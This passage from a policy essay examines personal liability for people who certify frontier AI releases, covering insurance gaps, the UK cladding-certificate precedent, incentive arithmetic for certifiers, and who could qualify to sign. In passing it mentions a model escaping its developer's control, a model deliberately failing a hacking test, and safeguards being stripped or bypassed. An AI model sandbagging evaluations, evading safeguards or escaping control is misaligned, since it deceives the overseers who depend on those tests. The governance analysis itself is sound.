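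Delaware lets companies buy insurance even for liabilities they could not lawfully indemnify. But insurers normally refuse to pay once a final judgment has established deliberate fraud.

D&O cover has other gaps for a certifier. Directors and officers usually share one limit, and legal fees count towards it, so the chief executive's defence could use up the money before the certifier needs it. Most policies also exclude claims for physical injury and property damage, the main harms a release law addresses. A company's general liability policy may cover its staff for such claims.

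An outside certifier, such as a partner in an IVO, would rely more on professional indemnity insurance, which pays for losses caused by negligent professional work. These policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. Someone who signs in 2027, retires in 2028 and is sued in 2030 therefore needs cover in 2030, when the original insurer may no longer sell it.

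### What stays with the signer

Nobody else can serve a certifier's prison sentence or professional ban. Many jurisdictions also bar insurers from paying criminal fines, and California bars them from covering losses that policyholders cause wilfully.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the penalties it imposes on their staff. It also forbids insurance against those penalties, although insurers may still cover the cost of fighting the case. The Prudential Regulation Authority has a similar ban on insurance, so Carlos Abarca, the former TSB executive, could not have passed his £81,620 fine to an insurer.

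| What the certifier faces | Can a Delaware company pay? | Can an insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | Yes, usually | Yes, usually |
| Damages to outsiders for an honest but careless mistake | Yes | Yes, up to the limit, unless an exclusion applies |
| Damages to the company itself | No | Often, under Side A |
| Damages for a proven, deliberate lie | Usually not | Usually not |
| A regulator's fine for carelessness | Yes, unless another law forbids it | Sometimes; UK financial regulators forbid it |
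| A criminal fine | Only if the certifier acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct unlawful | Usually not |
| Prison or a professional ban | No | No |

### A $10 million policy and a $1 billion loss

The FRONTIER Act and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, both treat about $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic. Suppose a certifier has $2 million in savings and, generously, a $10 million personal insurance policy. If a model she approved did $1 billion of damage, she could lose everything she owns, and she and her insurer could still pay victims at most 1.2% of their losses. Legal fees of $4 million would reduce that to 0.8%.

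Her incentive would also stop growing at $12 million, for the reason Shavell gave about injurers who cannot pay in full. If somebody insured her for the whole billion, victims would recover much more, but she would have no financial reason to insist on another month of tests. Without insurance, people with a house and a pension would be reluctant to sign, and the job might go to someone with few assets, whom the threat of damages would hardly affect.

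Insurers can preserve some of the certifier's incentive to be careful by leaving the first part of each loss with the policyholder, or by refusing to renew cover for someone who ignores their conditions. But these methods work only if insurers are willing to sell the policy.

### What insurers will sell

Insurers have been preparing since 2025 to remove AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed much broader wording, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests.

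CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think tank paper, brings these developments together. Its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, promotes IVOs and so has an interest in there being a coverage gap that verification might fill. The insurers' filings are better evidence than the paper's forecasts, but they only give insurers the option to exclude AI risks, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

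Berkley's wording would exclude any claim against a certifier over the release of a model, because every such claim involves an alleged use of AI. CSIS reports that insurers have filed exclusions for D&O, professional and general liability policies, so a certifier could lose her protection under all three.

Insurers have understandable reasons to be wary of covering AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that they cannot afford for one AI provider's mistake to turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurance works by pooling risks that rarely cause losses at the same time, but thousands of businesses now depend on the same few models. Past claims are little help in setting prices because, as CSIS notes, they range from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers also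 said that they often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI.

A few specialists sell AI cover. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay when a model performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million to customers that pass tests against its own standard. The larger of these limits would cover only 5% of a $1 billion loss.

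Frontier developers have found more cover, but far from enough. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal (2025), summarising that report, said another source put the figure significantly lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of the potential claims.

Anthropic warns in its share filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every conceivable danger in these documents, partly to protect themselves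 from lawsuits by investors, so the warnings are not forecasts. The filing's disclosures of rising D&O costs and a $1.5 billion settlement that insurance did not fully pay, which Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, are more telling.

A developer could instead set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Delaware allows captives to insure directors and officers if the policy excludes proven fraud and knowing violations of law. A captive can set aside money for a certifier, but most of that money still comes from the developer.

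The shortage may not last. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a dedicated market will develop as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and a certification law would need insurers from its first day.

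### The signature on a block of flats

Britain has already had a shortage of insurance for people whose sign-off others needed. In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders became reluctant to lend on high-rise flats and sales fell rapidly, according to the Government Actuary's Department in *Enabling flat sales in high-rise buildings*.

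In December 2019 a group led by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) introduced a form called EWS1. A qualified professional signs it to indicate whether a building's external walls need work, such as the removal of cladding. *Professional indemnity insurance scheme launched for EWS1 assessors* (2022), a notice from the Fire Industry Association (FIA), points out that the form has never been a legal requirement or a general certificate of safety. But many lenders insisted on it, so one missing signature could hold up every sale in a block.

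According to press reports in 2020, fewer than 300 fire engineers were qualified to sign for the harder cases. England has roughly 12,500 residential buildings over 18 metres tall, or more than 40 for each engineer, though many of the buildings did not need one.

Insurers made the shortage of signers worse. In July 2022 there was still a "significant shortage" of insurers willing to cover firms that assessed external walls, according to the FIA's *Government-backed PII scheme for EWS-1 assessors* (2022), and some buyers could not get the EWS-1 form they needed for a mortgage. Besides insurance, Insurance Times blamed a lack of funding, complicated repairs and the unexpectedly large number of tall buildings. Flat sales had fallen before the form existed, so the shortage of insured signers cannot have caused the original drop, though it probably slowed the recovery.

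The government first tried to reduce demand for the forms by announcing in November 2020 that buildings without cladding would not need one, which it expected to help the owners of about 450,000 homes. It also promised to train 2,000 more assessors. But RICS still expected a professionally registered fire engineer to make the overall assessment of high-risk buildings above 18 metres. The new assessors could survey the walls for that engineer, but they could do little about the shortage of signatures for those buildings.

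In February 2021 ministers promised state-backed insurance for building assessors, and it went on sale 19 months later, on 26 September 2022. SCOR UK provided the policies and the government reinsured them. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022) described the state's liability as unlimited, because there was no cap on the size of a claim. But the Government Actuary's Department estimated the expected losses at about £100 million, because the number of buildings to assess was limited.

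RICS had announced that the scheme would run for five years, but it closed after 13 months, having sold few policies. Ministers explained that their research showed assessors could now buy suitable insurance, according to a later statement in Parallel Parliament (2025).

The closure is weak evidence about whether state insurance works, because much else had changed by then. In January 2022 the national standards body published a common method for appraising external walls. A law passed that year protected many flat owners from repair bills, and in January 2023 six large lenders agreed to lend on many affected flats if money for repairs was in place. The scheme might have sold far more policies if it had been open in 2020.

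Ordinary negligence claims, with no special threat of prison, were enough to deter insurers from covering the cladding assessors. An AI certifier would be harder to insure, because nobody can yet estimate an upper limit on the harm from a frontier model in the way an actuary could at least count the buildings and estimate the cost of replacing their cladding.

### Four ways to share the risk

Lawmakers could give certifiers immunity from damages if they act in good faith. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs even broader immunity. Immunity for an individual certifier would cost victims very little, since they could hope to recover only about 1% of a $1 billion loss from her anyway. However, the developer must remain fully liable, and the immunity should not cover a regulator's penalties. A certifier can be careless and still act in good faith, so without those penalties, one who never read the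 test results might escape any consequence.

A state-backed pool could pay victims when private insurance runs out. CSIS favours a layered version. It cites a July 2026 industry report that suggested about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool worth tens of billions of dollars, and government money last. The report's 37 co-authors included staff from AIUC, Anthropic and OpenAI, so some work for companies that would benefit. CSIS also wants Congress to collect data on AI incidents before setting the terms. In the British scheme, ministers took 19 months to insure a much simpler risk, which is a reason to start designing a pool early.

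The law could instead require each developer to carry liability insurance, as Weil (2026) proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Weil, a law professor, argues that an insurer has a stronger reason than a paid auditor to judge risks accurately, because the insurer loses money when it is wrong. The policy would cover the developer's whole operation, and a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights would prompt a new assessment. An insurer could also demand to see the certifier's reasons before agreeing to cover a release.

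Experience with cyber insurance is less encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. Weil also accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, since an insurer that would go bankrupt has no more at stake than an auditor. He suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage if any one of them causes such a catastrophe.

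If OpenAI could find no more than $300 million of cover, a law that immediately required $1 billion might stop releases, or might only push developers into using captive insurers. Weil thinks it is healthy if a high premium forces a company to change course, but a company learns much less about its risk when no insurer will quote a price than when the price is high. The required amount should start near what insurers will sell and rise from there.

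The mildest penalty is to take away a careless certifier's right to sign. It can be imposed on someone with no savings, insurance cannot cover it, and it is the same whether the harm was $1 million or $1 billion. But it would do little to deter someone about to retire, and it would give victims nothing, so the developer would also need compulsory insurance.

These remedies work better together than alone. The developer and its insurers would compensate victims. An honest certifier would owe no damages, but a careless one would lose the right to sign and pay a fine that nobody could reimburse. At 15% of income, the rate the PRA applied to Abarca, a certifier earning $600,000 would pay $90,000, which is enough to make her read the test results and ask questions but too little to ruin her over one mistake.

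Legal fees should be exempt from the ban on reimbursement. Few people could pay lawyers for two years, which is how long the case against Tim Brown of SolarWinds lasted. The law should make the developer advance a certifier's fees and keep a separate Side A policy in her name for several years after she leaves, so that she can still defend herself if the developer goes bankrupt.

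## Over-caution, rubber-stamping and refusal to serve

A penalty that nobody can reimburse will change how a certifier behaves, though not always as lawmakers hope. Critics of personal liability warn of a "chilling" effect, a term that covers several problems. A nervous certifier may delay or refuse a model whose release would benefit the public. A good candidate may turn down the post. Staff may stop writing down their doubts in case a prosecutor reads them later. The company may launch in another country, or keep the model for internal use, which requires no signature.

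Over-caution gets more attention than rubber-stamping, but a certifier may also sign everything she is given. A remedy for one problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, a large bonus for each launch might persuade someone to take the post, but it would also encourage careless signing.

### When it pays to sign

Suppose a certifier cares only about her own finances. She signs if

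G > p × s × L

where G is her personal gain from the release, p is the chance that the model causes serious harm, s is the chance of a sanction if it does, and L is what the sanction would cost her, including lost earnings and some money value for time in prison. She will therefore sign for any model whose chance of harm is below G / (s × L).

In an illustrative case, an executive stands to gain $2 million from a release, mostly through shares. If the model causes harm, the executive faces a 50% chance of a sanction costing them $20 million, so the expected sanction is $10 million. The executive will therefore certify the release as long as the chance of harm is no more than 20%.

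Society should compare a model's benefit with its expected harm. If the benefit is $5 billion and a disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm, the model should not be released if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. The executive would certify a model with a 5% chance of disaster, although the expected harm would be $50 billion, ten times the benefit.

A salaried certifier who faces the same sanction but gains only $50,000 from a release would refuse any model with more than a 0.5% chance of harm, the same limit society should set. But she would keep that limit even if the worst the model could do were $10 billion of harm, when society should accept up to a 50% chance. She would refuse a model with a 5% chance of that harm, although releasing it would bring society $5 billion and cost it $500 million on average.

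| Who signs | Possible harm | Signs up to | Society should accept up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains $2 million | $1 trillion | 20% | 0.5% |
| Executive who gains $2 million | $10 billion | 20% | 50% |
| Salaried certifier who gains $50,000 | $1 trillion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Salaried certifier who gains $50,000 | $10 billion | 0.5% | 50% |

A single penalty can therefore be far too weak for catastrophes and too strong for ordinary harms, even for the same person, because the certifier weighs neither the public benefit nor the size of the harm. A penalty that rose with the harm would partly correct this. The right penalty for the salaried certifier would be $20 million after the trillion-dollar disaster and $200,000 after the smaller one.

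Pay matters as much as punishment, because halving the gain has the same effect as doubling the loss. Making the executive stop at 0.5% through punishment alone would require a loss of $800 million, which few people could pay. Cutting the executive's gain to $50,000 would have the same effect without changing the penalty.

By the same arithmetic, a modest fine of $90,000 with a 50% chance of being imposed costs the salaried certifier $45,000 on average. That is less than her gain from a release, so the fine alone would never stop her from signing. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of losing the right to sign. Removing her gain altogether would make her too cautious, since someone with nothing to gain from a release is always safer refusing.

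If the salaried certifier expects to lose her job and a year's pay of $600,000 for refusing, signing is worth $650,000 to her and her limit rises to 6.5%. That is 13 times what society should accept for the catastrophic model, so protecting her from retaliation matters a great deal. If the law required both her signature and the chief executive's, the more cautious of the two would decide, so her independence would be worth more to the public than the chief executive's signature.

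The model leaves out conscience, which stops many people from signing at risks they would accept on financial grounds alone. It also assumes that a certifier can't affect her chance of a sanction, whereas under a test of reasonable steps she can reduce it by being careful. If careful work cut that chance from 50% to 5%, the salaried certifier would certify AI models with up to a 5% chance of causing harm. More of the useful models would be released, but so would some that could cause a catastrophe, unless the regulator treated accepting such a risk as careless in itself. If paperwork alone were enough to protect her completely from a sanction, she would certify any model, whatever its risk.

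### Extra tests and lost releases

Doctors are the best-studied example of over-caution. "Defensive medicine" means ordering unnecessary tests, or avoiding risky patients and procedures, for fear of a lawsuit. In surveys covering about 36,000 doctors in 23 countries, roughly three-quarters said they practiced it.

The effect of liability on how doctors treat patients is harder to measure, because patients who can sue usually differ in other ways from those who cannot. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) addresses this problem by comparing patients in the US Military Health System. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their dependents can, and so can anyone in the system who is treated at a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue,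 and the closures were unrelated to their health.

Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower where patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. That effect is much smaller than one might expect from the surveys, although a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year could truthfully report practising defensive medicine.

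An AI certifier could be defensive in the same two ways. Extra tests would delay a release by a few weeks and might find something, while refusing difficult models would deprive the public of their benefits. The military study is also mildly discouraging for supporters of liability, since the extra spending produced no benefit that Frakes and Gruber could measure. But hospitals already have established tests for most illnesses, so an extra month of testing a new AI model is more likely to reveal something than repeating a patient's scan.

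The evidence from British banking is mainly opinion. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions about the Senior Managers Regime and concluded that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks and their senior figures*. Whether that is good depends on which risks they stopped taking. Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior insiders for *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Some described more conscientious decisions and others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves, and both accounts could easily be true of the same bank.

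### Turning down the job

Security chiefs have become more worried about personal liability since the cases against Joe Sullivan of Uber and Tim Brown of SolarWinds. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 78% of 650 chief information security officers were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The survey ran in July and August 2025 (Oxford Economics, *The CISO Report 2026*, 2026), a few months before the SEC dropped its case against Brown, so the concern may have eased since then.

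An earlier survey for the security company BlackFog asked IT decision-makers in the United States and Britain about the prosecutions. BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability* reports that 70 per cent said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the security chief's role. About a third saw a "no-win" situation, in which security chiefs face trouble inside the company if they report failings and prosecution if they don't. BetaNews gives the sample as 400 people, but Security Magazine's *70% of cybersecurity leaders influenced by personal liability concerns* (2024) gives it as more than 500.

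Splunk and BlackFog both sell security products, so they benefit when security chiefs feel exposed. The bigger problem is that security chiefs who worry about the job may not leave it. The same caution applies to more encouraging answers. In a survey of security chiefs in Australia and New Zealand, reported by IT Brief Australia, 44.3% said they would blow the whistle if their organisation wilfully ignored security rules and put the business at risk. Some of them would probably find this harder in practice.

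India provides much better evidence of what people do. A 2013 company law made independent directors, who sit on a board but do not run the business, personally liable for wrongdoing that they knew about and consented to, or that happened because they had not acted diligently. Companies could not indemnify them for misconduct, and few had insurance that would help. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, followed companies on the National Stock Exchange before and after the change.

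In the financial year before the law took effect in April 2014, 10.2% of independent directors left their boards. The next year 13.9% left, and resignations accounted for the increase. The proportion then fell to 8.6%. Departures among inside directors, whom the law did not affect, hardly changed.

The pattern of departures also fits a fear of liability. Directors were more likely to leave companies that had broken stock exchange rules, were hard for an outsider to monitor, or paid them little. Many who quit gave up all their independent directorships, and they were less likely than directors who had left earlier to take a new one the following year.

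But the law coincided with several other changes to the rules for boards. Listed companies had to appoint at least one female director, and new rules limited how many boards a person could sit on and for how long. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen still found the increase after excluding the directors and companies that these rules affected most. However, departures had already been rising for several years, so some of the jump might have happened anyway.

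The law drove away some directors whom companies would want to keep and some they could do without. Directors with doctorates became 6.7 percentage points more likely to leave, and those who had missed at least a quarter of meetings became 5.8 points more likely to. Men who joined boards after the change were about as well qualified as earlier recruits, but investors seem to have preferred the old directors. When a company replaced an independent director after the change, its share price reacted 1.16 percentage points worse on average than it would have before, though that estimate is only weakly significant.

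In 1999, by contrast, an American appeals court made it harder for shareholders to bring class actions for securities fraud. According to *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, affected companies then recruited better independent directors, though the improvement was limited to some types of candidate.

Personal accountability seems to have deterred British bankers less. Some interviewees told Hickman and Brener that it could put off candidates, especially for non-executive posts, but the general view was that it had made little difference to recruitment or retention. Reports that candidates demanded "danger money" did not match the interviewees' experience. This evidence is weaker than India's resignation figures, because interviews with people involved in the regime may miss those who declined to join it.

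An independent director can give up one part-time seat and keep the rest of a career. A release certifier would have a full-time job and more control over the decision, which might make the risk easier to accept. The Indian results suggest that a law would cause many departures at first but not a lasting exodus, and that better pay would help. The extra pay should be salary, which the certifier receives whether she signs or refuses, because a launch bonus of the same size would attract just as many candidates but weaken their judgement.

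Employers are also responding. BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns* reports that 65% of security chiefs surveyed by the security company Proofpoint said their organisation had taken steps to protect them from personal liability. This is more reassuring if their organisations pay for lawyers than if they reimburse penalties.

### What people write down

People may stop putting warnings in writing if those warnings can become evidence against them. The SEC used Tim Brown's internal presentations against him, and other security chiefs have surely noticed. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that personal exposure is influencing how security chiefs document their work, but not whether they now write more or less.

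In Hickman and Brener's full interview study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), participants all appeared to agree that documentation in British finance had improved. This makes sense under a test of reasonable steps, because a manager with good notes can show what steps they took.

British financial firms must give references when senior people change jobs, to stop bad managers from quietly moving to another firm. Hickman and Brener's interviewees said the fear of being sued led some firms to write these references cautiously or vaguely. Unlike a manager's own record of a decision, which protects the person who writes it, a frank reference mainly protects a stranger and exposes the writer to a lawsuit.

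Test reports on an AI model could suffer in the same way. A certifier would have good reason to record her questions, but a tester might hesitate to write "this evaluation is too easy to cheat" if the sentence could later end a colleague's career. The law could make it safer to write the warning than to omit it, by giving a defence only to testers who recorded the weaknesses they knew about. People could still raise doubts in conversation, but they would have a reason to write them down afterwards.

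### Signing everything

People can sign documents automatically even when their signatures carry legal weight. In 2010 it emerged that an employee of GMAC Mortgage, an American lender, had been signing about 10,000 documents a month for home repossessions. That left him about a minute for each, and many were sworn statements about files he had not checked. The threat of perjury charges did not deter him, presumably because nobody had ever enforced it against people in his position.

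Frontier developers make far fewer releases than that, so a certifier would have time to read the file. If she signs automatically, it is more likely because she trusts the team, because everyone expects the launch to go ahead, or because she thinks a sanction is unlikely. If the executive in the example put the chance of a sanction at 1% instead of 50%, the expected loss after a disaster would be $200,000, so a $2 million gain would outweigh it even if a disaster were certain.

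There is some good evidence that people take bigger risks when they have less to lose personally. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws protected part of a household's wealth from a banker's creditors, only if the banker married after the law passed. Banks run by people with this protection borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the bankers' liability had fallen most.

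Evidence from a more recent change in Nevada supports the same conclusion. In 2001 the state reduced the personal liability of company officers and directors. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen cite research that found affected companies lost value and had to correct their accounts more often.

Personal liability also seems to have made Indian directors attend more of their board meetings. Independent directors attended only about 75% of board meetings on average over the period, and more than a third missed at least a quarter. Among those who stayed, attendance was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the first year under the new law than in the two years before. The law also required directors to try to attend every meeting, and fees for attending rose at around the same time, so liability probably explains only part of the increase. Attendance is also a low standard for oversight, because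 a director can attend a meeting without paying attention.

A regulator trying to detect rubber-stamping would learn more from how often a certifier asked for another test or a change to the safeguards, and whether the company did what she asked, than from how often she refused to sign. A certifier who never refuses may be careless, or may be so demanding that the developer fixes every problem before asking her to sign.

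### Startups, open weights and China

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would hurt small companies. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) replies that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. A startup that built an app on another company's model would have had nothing to certify.

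The reply is convincing for a new law, but a threshold can become outdated. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier moves so quickly that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may struggle to comply. California's cost condition was meant to prevent this, since cheaper computing would otherwise have brought smaller companies over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's tests of revenue and spending should work similarly.

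Exempting small developers also carries a risk. Ball expects a capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a small company could train a model that would have needed a certificate the year before. That is acceptable if a year of public use has shown how to manage the dangers, but much less so if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because a drop in the model's cost doesn't make the weapon less deadly.

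Startups could also lose indirectly. If a certifier delays a large developer's model by two months, every company that planned to build on it waits too. An exemption cannot prevent this, and a certifier who thinks mainly about her own liability will give little weight to those companies' losses.

Developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint. Li said that SB 1047 would kill open models because it required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once other people have copies. According to Brookings, the final text limited that duty to models the developer still controlled. Publishing the weights would still have been risky if a jury might consider it careless. In 2024, Brookings notes, a determined person could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

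An officer could honestly sign a disclosure certificate that admitted this weakness, but would find it much harder to sign a risk certificate. Ball wrote in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the risk they added, though he thought this could change. Those benefits, such as open research and wider competition, go mainly to people outside the company. The certifier would bear the personal risk and receive almost none of the benefits, so a heavy penalty would probably stop some worthwhile open releases. If lawmakers want fewer open-weight releases, they should decide that openly instead of leaving the decision to an employee who fears prison.

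Ball's own proposal avoids some of this by offering a reward for voluntary certification. Developers certified by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This should make companies less reluctant to take part, but a developer with an unusually risky model could stay out, and victims of a certified model would lose some of their right to sue.

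One concern is that Chinese developers will release models while American ones wait for signatures. How much this matters depends on the length of the wait and the size of the lead. A one-month wait would use up most of a six-week lead but little of a one-year lead. A law could also require a certificate for every frontier model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it. The EU does this with medicines, so a factory in India cannot avoid the requirement if it wants to sell there. The rule would be hard to enforce against weights that anyone can download from a foreign website.

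Developers sometimes avoid a market because of its rules. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in the United States and Britain, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. The next year Meta said it would keep some of its Llama models out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Neither company faced a rule about personal certificates. No country yet has such a rule for frontier models, so nobody can have measured how many releases it would drive elsewhere. A large market such as the United States would be much more expensive to abandon than a small one.

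A release certificate would do less to slow a race in military or scientific AI, because the developer could keep training the next model and using the current one in-house. Exempting internal use weakens the objection about China, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their most capable models private. Extending the certificate to internal use would remove that reason, but it would also make any loss of the American lead much larger.

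Supporters of personal liability can fairly reply that a good-faith defence limits certifiers' fear of prosecution. Wiener made that point in the dispute over perjury in SB 1047, and Brookings adds that prosecutors seldom charge perjury and win convictions even less often. But a threat that remote would also have done little to deter a dishonest officer. Certifiers' behaviour depends on how likely they think a sanction is, and the surveys of security chiefs suggest that a few famous cases can frighten many people who have done nothing like what Sullivan did. Clear guidance on what counts as careful would help more than reassurance that prosecutions are rare.

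The law is also meant to cause some delay. Tsetis writes that personal liability makes leaders willing to slow down or say no even when they would lose money or a competitive edge. Suppose the $5 billion benefit from the example arrives evenly over a year, so a month's delay costs about $417 million. If a month of extra testing would lower the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.4% to 0.3%, it saves $1 billion on average and the delay is worthwhile. If the worst possible harm is $10 billion, the same reduction in risk saves only $10 million, and the certifier should sign without the extra month of testing.

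## Who could be qualified to certify

A release certifier would need the technical competence to judge evidence about every serious risk, access to that evidence, authority to stop the release, and independence from the people who profit from it. Hardly anyone has all four. The Qualified Person in a medicines factory is often the manufacturer's own employee, but the lack of independence matters less in that job because a written specification leaves the employer little to argue about.

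### Four requirements that conflict

It is hard for one person to be competent to certify a frontier model because the risks have so little in common. The model might help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network, or it might escape its developer's control. A virologist can tell whether the model's laboratory advice would work, but may not notice that the model failed a hacking test on purpose. The certifier must be able to recognise a weak test and know which specialist to ask, but need not run the tests.

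Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to files, since an auditor given a million documents is no better off than one given none. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access to models than the public did at the end of 2025.

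A certifier has authority if their refusal binds the company, and independence if they have no salary, shares, future contracts or friendships that depend on the launch. The independence requirement excludes many experts on frontier AI because they own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other shareholders join the team if they disclose their holdings. Barring all shareholders might leave too few auditors, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly.

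People usually get access and authority by working for the developer, which conflicts with independence. Inside knowledge creates the same conflict for the overseers that Thompson proposed. Outsiders may also lose their independence if they get close enough to understand the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it harder to criticise them.

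Distance from the developer also has drawbacks. Someone who left a developer three years ago may have sold the shares and lost touch with old colleagues, but will also know less about how the company now tests its models. Outsiders may also need the developer's money. Stan (2026) says in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in ran on credits that OpenAI paid for, and puts the computing charges for one investigation at $400,000.

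A law could give an outsider a veto and a right to see the files as soon as it took effect, but competence and independence would take much longer to build.

### Seven candidates

The table's ratings reflect the situation in the United States in December 2026, except that the IVO partner's rating assumes it has the powers in the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Candidate | Competence across the risks | Access to evidence | Authority to stop a release | Independence |
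|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Limited; relies on summaries | Complete | Complete | Very low |
| Chief technology officer | Strong on the model, weaker on biology | Complete | Considerable, but the chief executive can overrule it | Very low |
| Internal safety officer | Good, with specialists' help | Very good | Whatever the company grants | Low |
| Licensed outside professional | Deep in one field | Whatever the company allows | None | Fairly high, depending on who pays |
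| IVO's lead partner | Good, with a team | Very good | None; can refer an imminent danger to the government | Moderate, because the developer pays |
| Government official | Limited by staff and budget | Mostly voluntary | Some, through export controls | High from developers, low from politics |
| Panel of insiders and outsiders | Broadest | Good, but uneven | Depends on its voting rule | Mixed |

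The chief executive and the chief technology officer have the most power and the most to gain, so either would largely be certifying their own decision. The chief executive should therefore sign alongside at least one other person.

An internal safety officer is the best candidate inside the company, provided the law makes the officer's refusal binding. The officer would still be paid by the developer and would probably own its shares. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

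An outside professional working alone would have trouble covering biology, cyber security and loss of control, but an IVO partner could cover them with a team. Under the FRONTIER Act, that team could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models that the developer uses only internally. But as Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, the bill never requires anyone, in an IVO or in government, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

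An official has no stake in the developer's profits but may have political reasons for a decision. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton writes that the directive followed a tip from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, and that no systematic evaluation had shown Fable 5 to be riskier than its rivals. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The public could not tell whether officials had made a technical judgement or punished a company they disliked.

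None of the seven does well on all four requirements. The closest match is an internal safety officer with a legal veto, paired with an outside assessor whom the developer did not choose.

### Does a panel spread the blame again?

A panel could combine a biologist, a security specialist and an expert on loss of control. But if its members vote and jointly sign that "the panel is satisfied", the problem of many hands returns, because each member can say that the others were persuaded. A majority vote is also a bad way to use specialists, because members who know little about viruses can outvote the one expert on them.

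The panel works better if each member signs for a named risk and can block a release alone. Investigators then know whom to ask about, for example, the biology tests. But individual vetoes make the panel more cautious. Suppose each of five members wrongly refuses 5% of the models that should be released, and their mistakes are independent. The panel would then block about 23% of those models (1 − 0.95⁵).

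Some risks also don't belong to any single member's field. A model might give harmless answers about viruses and pass its security tests, yet become dangerous when it can operate laboratory equipment over the internet. The biologist and the security specialist could each reasonably think that checking for this was the other's job.

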